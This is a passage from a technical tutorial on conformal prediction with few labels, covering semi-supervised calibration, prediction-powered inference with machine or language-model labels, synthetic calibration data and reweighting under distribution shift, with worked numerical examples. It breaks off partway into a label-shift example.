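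Another theorem bounds the coverage from one particular calibration set. With 10 labels, 4,000 unlabelled inputs and 95% confidence, it puts coverage within about 2.1 percentage points of 1 − α + ε. However, the proof treats the 4,000 estimated scores as independent, although they all reuse the same ten biases. In the three-scan example, one label moved the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80, and if a million more unlabelled scans had been added, the errors in their estimated scores would still have come from A, B and C. Part of the randomness from a small labelled set therefore remains however large the unlabelled pool is. This fits the ImageNet results with the simple score, where adding 20,000 unlabelled images made almost no difference.

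SemiCP works only for classification. In regression with absolute errors as scores, the model's own prediction always scores zero, so every input has the same pseudo-score and the method cannot use it for matching. The theory also assumes that labelled and unlabelled inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution.

### Reweighting the labelled examples

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information*, use only true scores and change how much each one counts:

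1. Choose a few functions of the input, such as the predicted price of a house and the predicted size of the error.
2. Average each function over all the labelled and unlabelled inputs.
3. Give the labelled examples positive weights that add up to 1 and reproduce these averages. Among all such weights, take those with the largest sum of logarithms, which keeps them as even as possible.
4. Use the weighted quantile of the true scores as the threshold.

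Suppose 30% of all houses are villas, but 20 of the 50 labelled houses (40%) are villas. Each labelled villa gets a weight of 0.3/20 = 0.015 and each labelled flat 0.7/30 ≈ 0.023, instead of 0.02 for every house. If villas have larger errors, the unweighted threshold is too high, and the weights lower it. Weighting works for both regression and classification.

Wang and colleagues also work out how much their method can gain. With n labels and m unlabelled inputs, the variance of coverage in large samples is at least

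[α(1 − α) − V × m/(n+m)] / n,

where V measures how much the chance of coverage varies from input to input. Suppose half the inputs have 99% coverage and half have 81%. Then V is 0.09² = 0.0081 and α(1 − α) is 0.09, so even unlimited unlabelled data reduce the variance by only 9%. The rest comes from randomness in the labels, which inputs cannot reveal. If instead the sets always covered 90% of inputs and never the other 10%, V would be 0.09 and the variance could fall almost to zero. A very accurate and confident classifier is close to this second case, which helps to explain SemiCP's large gains on CIFAR-10.

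In regression simulations with 250 calibration labels and 2,500 unlabelled inputs, the better choices of function reduced the variance of coverage by about 20% on average, roughly as much as adding 60 labels would. There was no gain when the noise was the same for every input, as the formula predicts. On real data about graphics processor running times, the variance fell by about 30%.

Average coverage stayed near 90% in these simulations, but the proven guarantee is much weaker. Even if the user knows the averages in step 2 exactly, the bound on lost coverage includes a term of at least 16/√n. With 250 labels, this term exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees no coverage. Guaranteeing 80% coverage would take at least 30,000 labels.

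### Reusing training labels through label weights

Mazuelas needs no separate calibration labels at all. The method takes labels from the training set, but computes scores only on fresh unlabelled inputs, so it avoids the problem that errors on training examples are too small:

1. Train the classifier on all the labelled data.
2. For each unlabelled input, give every class a weight, with weights that add up to 1.
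3. Choose the weights so that the weighted pairs of input and class resemble the labelled training examples as closely as possible.
4. Compute the score of every class for every unlabelled input, and take the weighted quantile as the threshold.

Step 3 measures how similar the two sets are with a two-sample test, which compares the averages of many smooth functions over each set. Suppose 70% of the training scans of a certain kind show illness. The weights for similar unlabelled scans must then average about 0.7 for "ill" and 0.3 for "healthy", whereas the top-label method would give "ill" a weight of 1.

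With 1,000 unlabelled inputs and a 90% target, coverage averaged between 89% and 91% on eight of the nine datasets. Coverage varied between random splits about as much as it did with 1,000 true labels, and the prediction sets were about the same size. On the ninth dataset, pictures of the 26 letters, coverage was only 85%. The optimisation has one variable for every pair of input and class, so it also slows down as classes are added. With 10 classes and 3,000 inputs, it took up to several minutes.

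The experiments compared the unlabelled inputs with 1,000 labelled training examples, so they do not show how well the weights work when a user has only fifty labels in total.

Mazuelas proves that, with high probability, coverage is at least 1 − α minus a sampling error and an extra term. The extra term grows with the number of classes and with how abruptly the prediction sets change between similar inputs. For the Gaussian kernel used in the experiments, with 1,000 inputs on each side and 95% confidence, this term is at least 26 percentage points when sets average one class or more. The theorem then guarantees at most about 60% coverage for a 90% target. As with SemiCP, the experimental results are much better than the bound guarantees.

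### Steadier localised thresholds

A localised method adapts the threshold to the new input, mainly using calibration examples near it. This helps coverage in hard regions, but each threshold then depends on even fewer labels, so the size of the sets varies a great deal from one calibration set to another. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction*, reduce this variation with unlabelled inputs and labelled data from a related task. For example, a hospital may have many labelled scans from low-risk patients but few from high-risk ones. Their procedure is:

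1. Learn from the related task how scores are distributed for each kind of input.
2. Average these distributions over the unlabelled inputs from the target task, which gives an estimate of the overall score distribution.
3. Adjust the learned distributions so that the average agrees better with the few labelled scores from the target task. A penalty λ limits how far they can move.
4. Read the threshold off the adjusted average.

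The procedure returns the ordinary conformal threshold at λ = 0 and relies entirely on the related task when λ is very large. Min and colleagues pick the largest λ that keeps the threshold within a range set by the labelled scores. For a 90% target and a tolerance of two percentage points, this range corresponds to coverage between 88% and 92%. They prove that average coverage is at least 88%, even if the related task is misleading, as long as the labelled examples and the new case are exchangeable.

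In a simulation with 30 labels and 500 unlabelled inputs, the standard deviation of the average interval width fell from 1.12 to 0.88. With the best λ chosen in hindsight, it fell to 0.77. On protein measurements with 30 labels, the automatic rule reduced the standard deviation only from 0.53 to 0.49. The range is narrow with so few labels because a tolerance of two points spans just two neighbouring scores.

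Skipping the adjustment in step 3 was risky. On images of kidney tissue, the unadjusted threshold covered 99.8% of cases and increased the average prediction set from 4.3 classes to 7.6.

### Finding difficult inputs

Unlabelled inputs can also improve the widths of intervals while true labels alone set the threshold. Seedat, Jeffares and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adaptive Conformal Prediction Using Self-Supervised Learning*, do this for regression:

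1. Train a model f to predict the answer.
2. Train a second network, which shares f's internal representation, to restore entries hidden from each row of data. The user can include unlabelled rows.
3. On separate labelled examples, train a model σ to predict the size of f's error from the input and from the second network's error on it.
4. Divide each error on the calibration examples by σ(x) and calibrate as usual, as with the local thresholds learned by cross-validation.

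The second network's error can be computed for every new input, because the hidden entries are part of the input. If unusual houses have entries that are hard to restore and prices that are hard to predict, σ can use this error to widen the intervals for those houses. The full 1 − α guarantee still holds.

Adding the extra signal to the method made intervals 3% to 10% narrower on six datasets, even without unlabelled rows. Adding unlabelled rows narrowed them further. Most of the improvement came from inputs in sparse regions, where the intervals had been widest.

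Coverage still varies between calibration sets as much as it does in ordinary split conformal prediction. Step 3 also takes labels away from training or calibration, which is a serious drawback for a user who has only fifty.

### Choosing a method

The table lists what each method needs besides unlabelled inputs from the same source as the new cases.

| Method | Also needs | Guaranteed coverage |
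|---|---|---|
| Top label as the truth | a known accuracy of 1 − β | 1 − α − β on average |
| SemiCP | some labels and an accurate classifier | none that a user can calculate |
| Reweighted labels | some labels, and difficulty that varies with the input | close to 1 − α in large samples |
| Label weights | many training labels and few classes | 1 − α minus a large extra term |
| Stabilised localised threshold | some labels and a related labelled task | 1 − α minus the chosen tolerance |
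| Self-supervised difficulty signal | an ordinary calibration set | 1 − α on average |

A user who must guarantee a coverage level should set the threshold from true labels, raising it if necessary, and use unlabelled inputs only to improve the model or the interval widths. SemiCP is most attractive when the user needs no guarantee and the classifier's accuracy is above the target coverage. Ten labels are too few to confirm that the accuracy is this high, because a model with 75% accuracy gets all ten right about 6% of the time.

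## Adding machine-made labels and correcting their errors

SemiCP estimates the missing scores of unlabelled inputs, but adding more unlabelled inputs does not remove the errors in these estimates. Prediction-powered inference also uses machine-made labels, but it measures their average error on examples with true labels and subtracts it. A poor labeller therefore makes the final estimate noisier but does not bias it.

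### Correcting an average

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of its patients have an illness, or how often a model is wrong. It has n scans with true labels Y, N unlabelled scans, and a labeller f, which can be any model that did not train on those n labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the average of Y as follows:

1. Average the machine labels over the N unlabelled scans.
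2. Average the error f − Y over the n labelled scans.
3. Subtract the average error from the average machine label.

The first section used this method to correct the machine-labelled rate from 30% to 25%. Survey statisticians already knew the formula as the difference estimator. The estimate is right on average because the labeller has the same expected bias on both sets of scans, so the bias cancels.

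The average over the pool has variance σ²(f)/N, and the average error has variance σ²(Y−f)/n. The two sets of scans are independent, so the variance of the estimate is the sum, σ²(f)/N + σ²(Y−f)/n. With a large pool, the first term almost vanishes, leaving mainly the variance from averaging the labeller's errors.

A yes-or-no outcome that is positive half the time has variance 0.25. With n = 100 labelled scans and N = 10,000 unlabelled ones, the labelled scans alone give a standard error of √(0.25/100) = 0.050. If the machine labeller is wrong 10% of the time, with as many false positives as false negatives, its error is +1 or −1 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise, which has variance 0.10. Adding the machine's labels and correcting for their errors reduces the standard error to √(0.25/10,000 + 0.10/100) = 0.032. It would take about 244 labelled scans to get the same standard error without the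 machine's labels.

If the labeller is wrong 30% of the time, the standard error is 0.055, which is higher than it would be without the labeller. Here, the labeller reduces the standard error only if its error rate is below about 25%.

Machine-made labels are less likely to improve the estimate when the outcome is rare. If 3% of patients are ill, the variance of Y is only 0.029. A labeller that is right 95% of the time, again with balanced errors, has a larger error variance of 0.05, so using its labels makes the estimate worse.

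### Tuning the weight on the machine labels

A labeller that is wrong 30% of the time still carries some information. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, use it by giving the machine labels a weight λ:

estimate = (average of Y on labelled scans) + λ × (average of f on the pool − average of f on labelled scans).

The difference in brackets is zero on average, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. Setting λ = 0 ignores the labeller, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The variance is lowest at

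λ = Cov(Y, f) / [σ²(f)(1 + n/N)],

where it equals σ²(Y)/n × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)], with ρ the correlation between true and machine labels. For the example, this gives the following figures.

| Labeller | Correlation | Standard error at λ = 1 | Best λ | Standard error at best λ | Worth how many labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.8 | 0.032 | 0.79 | 0.030 | 273 |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 0.4 | 0.055 | 0.40 | 0.046 | 119 |
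| Wrong 50% of the time | 0 | 0.071 | 0 | 0.050 | 100 |

In large samples, the resulting confidence sets always improve on those from labels alone. The paper's abstract omits the large-sample condition, but it matters because the user has to estimate the best λ from the same few labels, which adds noise. For normally distributed data, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that the correlation must be at least 1/√(n−2) for the tuned method to beat labels alone. This minimum is 0.35 with ten labels and 0.10 with 100, which most useful labellers will exceed.

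### Training the labeller on the same labels

So far we have assumed that someone else supplies the labeller. If a hospital has to train its own on the same 100 labels, it cannot use those labels to measure the labeller's error, because a model's errors are smaller on its training examples than on new ones. Splitting the labels leaves fewer for training and fewer for measuring error.

Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use cross-validation instead. Their method reuses labelled data and adds unlabelled data at the same time:

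1. Divide the n labels into K folds and train K labellers, each without one fold.
2. Average the predictions of all K labellers over the pool.
3. For each labelled example, compute the error of the labeller that did not see it.
4. Subtract the average of these errors.

In symbols, the estimate is

(1/KN) Σⱼ Σᵢ fⱼ(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σⱼ Σ_{i in fold j} (fⱼ(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

The estimate is unbiased because no labeller's error is measured on its own training examples. Confidence intervals are harder to justify because the K labellers share most of their training data, so the terms in the estimate are no longer independent. Zrnic and Candès prove that normal-theory intervals become valid in large samples if the labellers are stable, meaning that their predictions converge as n grows, even if they don't become accurate. Estimating the variance requires fitting more models on random subsets of the labels,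 and the simulations used 30 of these extra fits.

The table shows the standard deviation of the interval's lower end across repeated draws of the labels. The split method trained its labeller on half the labels in the simulations, on 20% for the income data, and on 10% for the forest and galaxy data.

| Quantity estimated | Labels | Labels alone | Split labels | Cross-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
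| Simulated mean, inputs uninformative | 100 | 0.212 | 0.384 | 0.269 |
| Simulated mean, inputs explain half the variance | 100 | 0.191 | 0.275 | 0.177 |
| Simulated mean, inputs explain everything | 100 | 0.214 | 0.105 | 0.059 |
| Deforested share of the Amazon | 319 | 0.0195 | 0.0200 | 0.0158 |
| Share of spiral galaxies | 10,000 | 0.0037 | 0.0036 | 0.0029 |
| Regression of income on age and sex | 37,757 | 14.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 |

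On the three real datasets, cross-prediction reduced the variation about as much as 50% to 70% more labels would have. All three methods came close to their target coverage. On the income data, the split method's intervals were wider on average than those from labels alone, but using cross-validation instead made them narrower. When the inputs were uninformative, though, cross-prediction with 100 labels was about as noisy as an ordinary average of 62 labels, because it has no weight λ to switch the labeller off.

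Zrnic and Candès also tried two shortcuts on the deforestation data. Leaving out the subtraction made the intervals much narrower, but their coverage fell sharply. Training a single labeller on all the labels and measuring its errors on those same labels reduced coverage less, and the loss shrank as labels were added.

### From averages to miss rates

A miss rate is also an average. It gives each case 1 if the prediction set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise, so the same correction applies. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, use it to set a threshold with the stronger kind of guarantee, in which one particular predictor has a miss rate of at most α with probability 1 − δ:

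1. Start with a threshold q so high that the sets contain every answer, and lower it in small steps.
2. At each q, compute the miss rate against the machine labels on the pool. Add the true miss rate on the labelled examples and subtract their miss rate against the machine labels.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the result, valid with probability 1 − δ.
4. Stop as soon as the bound reaches α, and keep the last q before that.

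The procedure can test many thresholds and still fail with probability at most δ. It fails only if it accepts the first threshold whose true miss rate is too high, and the bound at that threshold is wrong with probability at most δ.

Einbinder and colleagues offer three bounds. The simplest treats the corrected miss rate as normally distributed. The second pairs each labelled example with its own block of pool inputs, which gives n independent numbers between −1 and 2, and applies a bound on their average that holds at any sample size. The third bounds the pool's miss rate and the correction separately with exact binomial limits, dividing δ between them. To make the correction a yes-or-no quantity, it counts only cases where the set misses the true label but contains the machine label, which can only make the bound more cautious.

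They tested the normal-approximation, binomial and block versions on ImageNet with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, which means coverage should fall below 85% in at most 10% of trials. With 130 labels, the normal approximation fell below 85% in 18% of trials. The binomial version kept its guarantee and did better than labels alone when there were few labels, but the block version did better than the binomial one as the number of labels grew. Adding the machine labels to the calibration set without correcting their errors gave invalid coverage.

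In this experiment the same classifier made the sets and the machine labels. Each machine label is the classifier's top class, which always has the lowest score, so a set that leaves it out must be empty. The pool therefore shows only how often sets are empty, which the user could count without machine labels, though this still helps somewhat. If 15% of sets miss the true answer and 10% are empty, the user needs true labels only to estimate the other 5%, and with 130 labels the standard error falls from 3.1 to 1.9 percentage points. When Einbinder and colleagues replaced some of the wrong machine labels with true ones, coverage varied less and the sets shrank, so an independent and more accurate labeller should help more.

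In another test, a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, classified film reviews as favourable or not and could stop reading each one early. The risk was the share of reviews that it got wrong by stopping early but would have classified correctly after reading the whole text. This risk had to stay within 10%, with 99% confidence. With 300 labels and 50,000 unlabelled reviews, the binomial version let the model stop earlier than labels alone did at most points in the text, but the block version never let it stop early. With 4,000 labels, the block version did better than labels alone, and the binomial version no longer did.

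### Calibrating on generated examples

A generative model can supply complete examples, with inputs as well as labels. Asked for a picture of a golden retriever, it produces an image whose label is known in advance. Bashari, Maor Lotan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, calibrate on such examples but use real ones to limit the damage if the images are unrealistic. They describe their method, SPI, as a mapping between real and synthetic scores, but it reduces to a short rule:

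1. Compute the nonconformity scores of m real and N synthetic labelled examples.
2. Take the conformal threshold from the synthetic scores.
3. If this threshold is below a certain real score, raise it to that score. If it is above a certain higher one, lower it to that one.

The positions of the two limiting scores depend only on m, N, α and a parameter β, which Bashari and colleagues set to 0.4. With 15 real examples, 1,000 synthetic ones and a 90% target, the limits are the 13th smallest and the largest of the real scores. By the usual ranking argument, average coverage is then between 13/16 (81%) and 15/16 (94%), even if the synthetic data are nonsense. These coverage bounds still hold if the user selects or adjusts the synthetic data to resemble the real examples, as long as the number selected is fixed beforehand.

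Bashari and colleagues tested the 90% coverage target on medical spending, using an older survey as the synthetic data and 15 recent records per age group as the real data. Coverage was close to 90% and varied less than with the real records alone.

SPI's image results are less impressive than they look. With 15 real ImageNet photographs and a 95% target, split conformal prediction had to include all 30 classes, because a 95% set needs at least 19 labels. SPI, using images generated by Stable Diffusion, gave much smaller sets. But at this target, SPI's threshold is never below the largest of the 15 real scores. Using that score as the threshold guarantees 93.75% coverage without synthetic images, and the resulting sets are never larger than SPI's. Anyone who accepts 93.75% coverage instead of 95% can therefore get the whole reduction in size without the generated images. Those images can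 only raise the threshold, which brings average coverage closer to 95% if they are realistic.

The limits are needed because calibrating on the generated images alone gave too little coverage for some classes. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) extends the approach from prediction sets to hypothesis tests and other kinds of error control.

### The average outcome at one input

An overall rate may be of little use to a doctor who wants to know the chance of illness for patients like the one in the room. Sui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference*, estimate the average outcome at a chosen input x₀. They learn a weight function w from the unlabelled inputs, which concentrates on cases near x₀, and then apply the correction to weighted averages. Apart from a common scaling factor, the variance is

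Var(w(X)(Y − f(X)))/n + Var(w(X)(f(X) − θ))/N,

where θ is the average being estimated. The terms are the same as before, with weights.

Weighting greatly reduces the effective sample size. If the weights selected only the 5% of patients most like this one, 2,000 labels would act like 100 and 200,000 unlabelled scans like 10,000. Those are the sample sizes in the first example, so using a labeller that is wrong 10% of the time would again reduce the standard error from 0.050 to 0.032. In tests on census incomes and blog comments, Sui and colleagues report intervals that kept their coverage and were much narrower than those from weighted labels alone.

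For a yes-or-no outcome, the result is an interval around a probability, such as 60% to 72%. This does not conflict with the theorem that rules out useful prediction sets with 90% coverage at every input, because Sui and colleagues assume that the average outcome changes smoothly with the input, and their coverage guarantee holds only in large samples. The interval also describes an average over similar patients. For house prices, an interval for the average price of similar houses would be far narrower than one meant to contain the price of a single house.

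### Learning local thresholds from machine labels

Machine labels can also help set the width of each prediction interval. The section on cross-validation described a method that learns a separate score threshold q(x) for each input and then calibrates on held-out labels. The learned q(x) is unreliable with fewer than a hundred labels. Chen and Li (2026), in *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction*, add machine labels when learning q(x).

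The usual way to learn a 90% quantile is to minimise the pinball loss. This loss is 0.9 times the gap between the score and the threshold when the score is above the threshold, and 0.1 times the gap when it is below. A threshold that is £10,000 too low for a house therefore gives a loss of £9,000, and one that is £10,000 too high gives a loss of £1,000. The average loss is lowest when 90% of scores fall below the threshold.

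Write ℓ(q; S) for this loss, S for a score computed with a true label, and S† for the score of the same example with its machine label. S̃ is a machine-label score from the pool. Chen and Li minimise

average of ℓ(q; S) over labelled examples + λ × [average of ℓ(q; S̃) over the pool − average of ℓ(q; S†) over labelled examples].

As in PPI++, the bracketed term is zero on average for any fixed threshold function because the same labeller scores both sets of inputs. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased even if the labeller is biased.

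The final calibration is split conformal prediction with S − q(x) as the score, using only true labels that were not used to learn q. It gives a correction γ, and the prediction set for a new input contains every answer whose original score S is at most q(x) + γ. Because q is fixed before calibration, the usual ranking argument applies and average coverage is at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds even if bad machine labels distort q, though the sets may then be too large for some inputs and too small for others.

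The correction γ also removes any error that is the same everywhere. If q is £10,000 too high for every house, γ comes out £10,000 lower and the sets don't change. But γ can't remove an error that is positive for flats and negative for villas, so Chen and Li judge a labeller by whether it improves the shape of q.

### Results on eight regression datasets

Chen and Li divided each test set into 30 groups of similar inputs and compared coverage in each group with the target. The table gives the root mean square of these gaps, in percentage points. The "quantile regression" columns show a related method that first learns the lower and upper ends of the interval directly, then calibrates. The machine-label columns use λ = 1 for the local threshold.

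| Dataset | One threshold for all | Local threshold, labels only | Local threshold, machine labels added | Quantile regression, labels only | Quantile regression, machine labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 7.7 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Diamonds | 11.4 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Gas turbine | 9.0 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Naval propulsion | 10.1 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
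| Graphics processors | 7.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Superconductors | 9.0 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Video transcoding | 7.5 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Wave energy | 11.5 | 8.2 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 9.9 |

Machine labels reduced the gap for both methods on seven of the eight datasets, all except wave energy, where each prediction has 49 outputs. Average coverage stayed between 88.2% and 91.9% for every method and dataset, and the sets became smaller on average. Part of the remaining gap comes from the final calibration. For bike sharing, that step used about 87 labels, so even overall coverage has a standard deviation of about three points, which adding machine labels cannot reduce.

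However, the labeller was a random forest trained on 16% of each dataset, while local threshold learning and final calibration shared 1%. For bike sharing, that is about 2,800 true labels compared with 174. The results show how much a good existing labeller helps someone who cannot access its training data, but a user with only 174 labels in total may not do as well.

The gains shrank as the number of true labels grew. On the diamonds dataset, the reduction in the mean squared gap fell by more than four fifths when Chen and Li quadrupled the labels for both the base model and calibration. The number of machine labels mattered less. On bike sharing, machine labels for 5% of the dataset gave nearly three quarters of the improvement that 40% gave, and on the graphics processor data 5% worked better than 40%. Choosing λ by cross-validation did worse than fixing it at 1 on six datasets, another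 sign that tuning can hurt when labels are few.

In the same comparison, SPI had a larger gap than ordinary split conformal prediction on all eight datasets. SPI is designed for calibration sets too small to use alone, and the ones here had more than a hundred labels.

It is not fully clear why the corrected loss helps. Chen and Li prove that, to a first approximation, it gives no benefit if the model for q can represent the true quantiles and the machine scores add no information about the true scores beyond the inputs. A fixed random forest meets the second condition. They attribute the gains to places where the model for q is systematically too high or too low. In their main check for other causes, they shuffled the machine scores among the inputs and found that the true pairings did better. But that check used a simpler method, which adds the pool's loss without subtracting anything,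 so it supports the corrected version only indirectly.

### Language models as labellers

Chen and Li also tried general-purpose language models on HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot answers that people rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A network predicted the five ratings, and the score was the largest of its five errors, so each prediction set was a five-dimensional box with sides of equal length. Each of the 20 runs used 100 answers with both human and machine ratings, 400 with only machine ratings, and another 400 human ratings for final calibration.

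| Labeller | Machine-only ratings | Cost per run | Mean squared gap | Coverage in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | 0.00665 | 73.8% |
| Flash, the cheaper model | 400 | $0.053 | 0.00502 | 76.3% |
| Pro, the dearer model | 400 | $0.169 | 0.00400 | 77.3% |
| Pro, at Flash's cost | 55 | $0.053 | 0.00533 | 77.1% |

Pro reduced the mean squared gap by 40% and Flash by 25%. Yet both models predicted the human ratings less accurately than a constant guess of the median rating, with average errors of 0.85 points for Pro and 0.71 for Flash, against 0.68 for the constant guess. To be useful for a threshold, a machine rating needs to put an answer's score on the correct side of it. Averaged over answers above and below the threshold, Pro did so 70% of the time, Flash 64%, and the constant guess 50%, the same as chance. A labeller with a larger average error can therefore be more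 useful for a threshold than one with a smaller error.

The corrected method aims to reduce the pinball loss, so it is awkward for the theory that this loss rose on held-out human ratings, from 0.056 to 0.061 with Flash and 0.062 with Pro. Chen and Li correctly point out that a lower loss need not mean more even coverage, but this leaves the improvement in coverage without a direct explanation. Several answers shared a prompt, so the ratings were not independent, and Chen and Li treat the coverage figures as descriptive.

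### When a cheap labeller is worth using

Whether machine labels are worth adding depends on the correlation ρ between the true and machine versions of the quantity being averaged. With a large unlabelled pool and the best λ, n true labels give an estimate about as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) true labels would alone. A correlation of 0.3 adds 10% to the effective number of labels, 0.5 adds a third, 0.8 nearly triples it, and 0.9 multiplies it by about five. For a miss rate, ρ is the correlation between missing the true label and missing the machine label, which can be low even when the labeller is accurate.

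In the first example, a labeller that is wrong 10% of the time adds the equivalent of 173 true labels to the original 100. If a true label costs £20, that is worth about £3,460, or 34p for each of the 10,100 machine labels. A pool of 1,000 would add the equivalent of 139 true labels, so the first thousand machine labels are worth far more than the rest. Language models cost much less than 34p per label, at about a hundredth of a cent per rating for Flash, so price will rarely determine whether to use them.

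A sensible rule is to run the labeller on the existing labelled examples first and use it if the correlation is clearly above 1/√(n−2). The margin matters because a correlation of 0.2 measured on 100 labels has a standard error of about 0.1. With fewer than about 20 labels, the correlation is too uncertain to rely on, and a weight chosen in advance is safer than a tuned one.

The correction fails if the labelled examples are not a random sample from the same source as the pool. Suppose doctors label only difficult scans, on which the machine's rate is 9 percentage points too high, while on the whole pool it is 3 points too high. Subtracting 9 makes the estimate 6 points too low, and a larger pool makes this wrong estimate look more precise. The correction also fails if the machine labeller changes between the two sets, for instance because a provider updates the language model or someone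 edits the prompt after labelling the first batch.

The other common mistake is reusing the correcting labels. They must not also train the labeller, except through cross-prediction. Trying ten labellers and reporting the narrowest interval also uses them twice. For prediction sets, the final calibration labels must not influence any earlier choice, including λ, the prompt and when to stop training. Intervals based on the normal approximation can fail with a hundred labels even when everything else is done correctly, as the ImageNet test showed, so a strict guarantee requires the exact bounds.

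## Using unlabelled data from deployment when conditions change

The corrections in the last section fail when the labelled examples and the unlabelled pool come from different sources. This usually happens when a hospital lends its model to a clinic. The clinic has many scans but no confirmed diagnoses, and its patients differ from those whose labels were used to set the conformal threshold. How much the clinic's unlabelled scans can help depends on what has changed between the hospital and the clinic.

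| What changes | What stays the same | Example | Can unlabelled inputs repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs (covariate shift) | The chance of each label for a given input | The clinic's patients are older | Yes, if the old data include every kind of new input |
| The mix of classes (label shift) | What inputs look like within each class | An epidemic makes an illness more common | Yes, if the old data include every class and the model can tell them apart |
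| The relation of label to input | Nothing the user can rely on | Doctors adopt a broader definition of the illness | No |

The user often can't tell from the inputs alone which of the first two rows applies, as in the symptom example in the first section, and has to choose based on what they know about the setting. For example, an epidemic suggests label shift.

### Reweighting when the mix of inputs changes

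Suppose the hospital calibrated on 400 labelled scans, half from patients under 60 and half from older patients. Its threshold gives 97% coverage for the younger patients and 83% for the older ones, which averages to 90%. At the clinic, 90% of patients are older, so coverage falls to 0.9 × 83% + 0.1 × 97% = 84.4%, even though the probability of each label for a given scan has not changed.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by weighting the calibration scores. The weight w(x) is the frequency of input x in the new place divided by its frequency in the old one. Here it is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for older patients and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for younger ones. Nobody knows these frequencies for whole images, but a classifier can estimate their ratio:

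1. Mark the calibration inputs 0 and the clinic's unlabelled inputs 1, and train a classifier to tell them apart. Call its probability of a 1 p(x).
2. Set w(x) = p(x)/(1 − p(x)). If one place supplied more scans than the other, all the weights are off by the same factor, which cancels in the next step.
3. For a new input x, give calibration score i the weight w(xᵢ)/(Σw(xⱼ) + w(x)). Give the remaining weight, w(x)/(Σw(xⱼ) + w(x)), to an infinitely large score, which stands in for the unknown score of the new case.
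4. Use as the threshold the smallest score at which the weights of all scores up to and including it add up to at least 1 − α.

Equal weights give the ordinary split conformal threshold. If the weights are exactly right, average coverage in the new place is at least 1 − α. If the new case's weight in step 3 is more than α, the prediction set contains every possible answer. With calibration weights that add up to 400 and α = 0.1, this happens when w(x) exceeds 44.4.

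The exact guarantee no longer holds when the weights are estimated, but moderate errors in them often reduce coverage only slightly. Suppose the estimated weights imply that 80% of the clinic's patients are older when the true figure is 90%, and coverage differs by 10 percentage points between the age groups. The error then lowers coverage by 0.1 × 10 = 1 percentage point.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They calibrated on a quarter of the data and resampled the test cases to change the distribution of two of the five features. The table shows average coverage over 5,000 trials, for a target of 90%.

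| Method | Test cases | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | Unchanged | 90.2% |
| Ordinary split conformal | Shifted | 82.2% |
| True weights | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weights from logistic regression | Shifted | 91.0% |
| Weights from a random forest | Shifted | 91.0% |

The test favoured logistic regression because the researchers had created the shift with the same formula that logistic regression fits. In about 2% of cases, the random forest estimated p(x), the probability that an input was new, as 1, which made the input's weight infinite. The researchers therefore kept p(x) between 0.01 and 0.99, which caps the weights at 99. Even so, the forest's intervals varied more in length, and some were much longer.

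Weights are harder to estimate for images than for five features. A classifier may distinguish the hospital's scans from the clinic's perfectly by the marks each scanner leaves in the corner, which makes every weight extreme for a reason unrelated to illness. Knowing what drives the change helps. If only the age mix differs, and scans within an age group look alike in both places, the weights depend on age alone. Tibshirani and colleagues note that, in such a case, the second hospital can share its other patient data but keep a sensitive detail such as each patient's sex private, giving only the overall proportion.

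### Effective sample size

Weighting makes the threshold less stable, because a few heavily weighted scores largely determine it. The usual rule of thumb for measuring this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². In the example, 200 scans have weight 1.8 and 200 have weight 0.2. The weights add up to 400 and their squares to 656, so the effective sample size is 400²/656, or about 244, instead of 400. The standard deviation of coverage rises from about 1.5 percentage points to 1.9.

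The rule worked well in the aircraft experiment. Ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data, calibrated with only the effective number of examples, had almost the same spread of coverage as the weighted method.

When the hospital's scans overlap poorly with the clinic's, weighting can leave very few effective examples. If four of the 400 scans have weight 90 and the others 0.1, they count as about five equally weighted scans. A weighted threshold from such data is close to a guess, even though the calibration set looks large. If the clinic treats children and the hospital never did, reweighting can't help, because the old labels contain no information about children.

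*Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) proves a limit on how far the miss rate from one calibration set can exceed α. With weights of at most B, m calibration labels and confidence 1 − δ, the main term is B√(2 ln(4/δ)/m), so doubling the largest weight quadruples the labels needed to keep this term the same. The limit is too loose for planning, and the effective sample size is more useful. For example, with B = 1.8, 400 labels and 95% confidence, the main term alone is 27 points, so a 90% coverage target comes with a guarantee of at most 63%.

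### Correcting for changed class frequencies

Under label shift, the model's error rates within each class stay the same, so we can estimate how common each class has become from how often the model predicts each one. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 labelled scans that the model did not train on.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted ill | 160 | 80 |
| Predicted healthy | 40 | 720 |

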